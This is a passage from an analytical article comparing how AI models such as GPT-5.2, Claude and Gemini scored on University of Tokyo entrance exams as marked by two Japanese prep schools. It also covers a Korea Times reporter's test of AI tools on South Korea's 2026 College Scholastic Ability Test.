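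Toshin's method is better documented and easier to repeat. Anyone with the question papers and answer sheets could prepare the same typed questions and calculate the same length limits. LifePrompt's test covers more of the admissions process, because it includes the Common Test and a second university. It is also harder, since the models have to read whole pages.

The tests differ in so many ways that no single difference explains a gap between their scores. For example, typed text might raise a score while a stricter mark scheme lowers it. Agreement between the scores is more informative, because two teams that prepared and marked the papers separately are unlikely to have made all the same mistakes.

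### GPT-5.2 under two sets of markers

GPT-5.2 is the only model that both LifePrompt and Toshin tested. Toshin doesn't name the version it used, but since it earned full marks in mathematics, it was probably Thinking, which LifePrompt used, or the more powerful Pro.

| GPT-5.2 at Tokyo | LifePrompt and Kawaijuku | Toshin |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities mathematics | 100% | 100% |
| Humanities second stage, overall | about 78% (estimate) | at least 80% |
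| Science second stage, overall | about 90% (estimate) | at least 80%, below Claude's score |

The humanities result is the most useful because an error of a few points per subject could erase GPT-5.2 Thinking's lead over the best human applicant. Markers at Toshin, the second school, gave GPT-5.2 at least 352 points. Adding its roughly 107 Common Test points would bring the total to at least about 459, which is 25 points above the top applicant's 434. LifePrompt's total for the model was 452.

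In science, Toshin's minimum of 352 points also gives a total of about 459, only about 6 points above the top Science III score. The actual lead was probably larger, because 80 percent is the lowest score consistent with Toshin's statement. But GPT-5.2 ranked below Claude, whose best total didn't reach 90 percent, so Toshin gave it somewhat less than the roughly 90 percent it got from Kawaijuku.

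Both tests support the claim that the model outscored every successful applicant to Tokyo. But both schools used their own marking schemes and knew that the answers came from AI. If prep schools generally mark more generously than the university's examiners, comparing the two schools' scores wouldn't reveal it.

Toshin's total is also relevant to the 25 percent that Kawaijuku gave GPT-5.2 Thinking for world history. If the model had done equally badly in Toshin's test and Toshin had counted the paper, it would have needed about 86 percent across Japanese, English and its other history or geography subject to reach 352, even with full marks in mathematics. That would be surprising, since Toshin found that the models tended only to summarise the sources in Japanese history.

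More likely, the model wrote a better world history paper for Toshin, or Toshin's total included geography instead. The clear length limits or a luckier attempt could explain a better paper. The world history marks from Toshin's test would help show whether the 25 percent reflects a lasting weakness.

The rankings are harder to interpret. In LifePrompt's test, GPT-5.2 Thinking beat Gemini by 7 points in science and lost to it in humanities. In Toshin's, it came last in both. Toshin used newer versions of Gemini and Claude but no newer GPT model, so improvements in Gemini and Claude may explain the change. Differences in marking could also explain it, especially in science, where GPT's lead over Gemini had been small.

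Going by Toshin's ranking, ChatGPT was probably not the best model available for the 2026 exam when applicants sat it. LifePrompt's result shows that GPT-5.2 Thinking beat the human applicants, but it can't show that ChatGPT was ahead of the models Google and Anthropic were selling that week.

### Trouble with figures and full marks in mathematics

Toshin reported that in mathematics the models could now explain their reasoning accurately as well as reach the right answer, which agrees with what Kawaijuku's instructors found. But it also reported that the models struggled with questions that required reading a figure, and that Claude couldn't produce the sketch on the science paper, where GPT-5.2 Thinking earned full marks in LifePrompt's test.

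These results don't necessarily conflict, because the model that failed to draw was Claude. Toshin named only the humanities paper as one on which all three models earned full marks, so at least one must have lost points in science. Claude's missing sketch would be enough to explain that. GPT-5.2 may have solved the science paper perfectly in both tests.

Kawaijuku's instructors may also have accepted a description instead of a drawing. GPT-5.2 Thinking could have conveyed all the mathematics in a sketch by giving the equations of the boundary curves, the points where they meet and whether the region includes its boundary.

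The models' trouble reading figures is more puzzling, since both companies supplied the figures as images. Toshin described the problem as general to the models and didn't say how many points each one lost. GPT-5.2 may have read the figures better than the others, or misread them mainly in subjects other than mathematics. The second explanation is compatible with its results in LifePrompt's test, where its physics and chemistry scores at Tokyo were above 90 percent but not reported as perfect.

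Even if Kawaijuku graded the sketch generously, it would make little difference to the science total. The paper's six questions total 120 points, or about 20 each. If Kawaijuku had given no credit for the whole question, GPT-5.2 Thinking would still have scored about 30 points more than the top Science III applicant.

### A keyed test in South Korea

In November 2026, Jung, a reporter at the Korea Times, gave three AI tools the English reading and mathematics papers from that year's College Scholastic Ability Test, South Korea's national university entrance exam. Jung checked their answers against the official key, which removed the problem of marking, but the test had looser controls.

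The papers had 28 English reading questions and 46 mathematics questions. Jung left out English listening but included all three elective mathematics sections, although a student takes only one. Claude Opus 5.5, a paid model, answered all 74 questions correctly. The free version of Perplexity, an AI search tool, got 71, and the free version of ChatGPT got 60.

Most of the lost points came from questions the tools didn't answer. ChatGPT marked 12 mathematics answers as unconfirmed and got only 2 wrong. Perplexity made one error, on the area of a triangle inside a hexagonal prism. According to its own later account, it submitted that answer without finishing a reliable calculation. It also left two questions blank because it couldn't reliably extract a chart and a graph from the PDF.

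Claude also had trouble with the file. According to its output, the formulas had come through as garbled text, so it converted the pages into images and read those. The format in which questions are supplied can therefore affect a score even when the marking is mechanical. LifePrompt avoided this problem by supplying images from the start, and Toshin avoided it by preparing the text separately.

Jung set the model's effort level to "High" and used a very simple prompt that asked Claude to solve the questions and give the answers. Claude ran Python to check two probability questions by listing every possible case, which no student could do in the exam room. The reported time of less than five minutes was Claude's own estimate.

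The article doesn't mention whether the tools could search the web. It appeared the day after the exam, and the official answers were already public when Jung checked the results. Perplexity evidently didn't copy those answers, since it is built around web search and still missed three questions. A perfect score is harder to interpret, because Claude could have achieved it by solving every problem or by looking some of them up.
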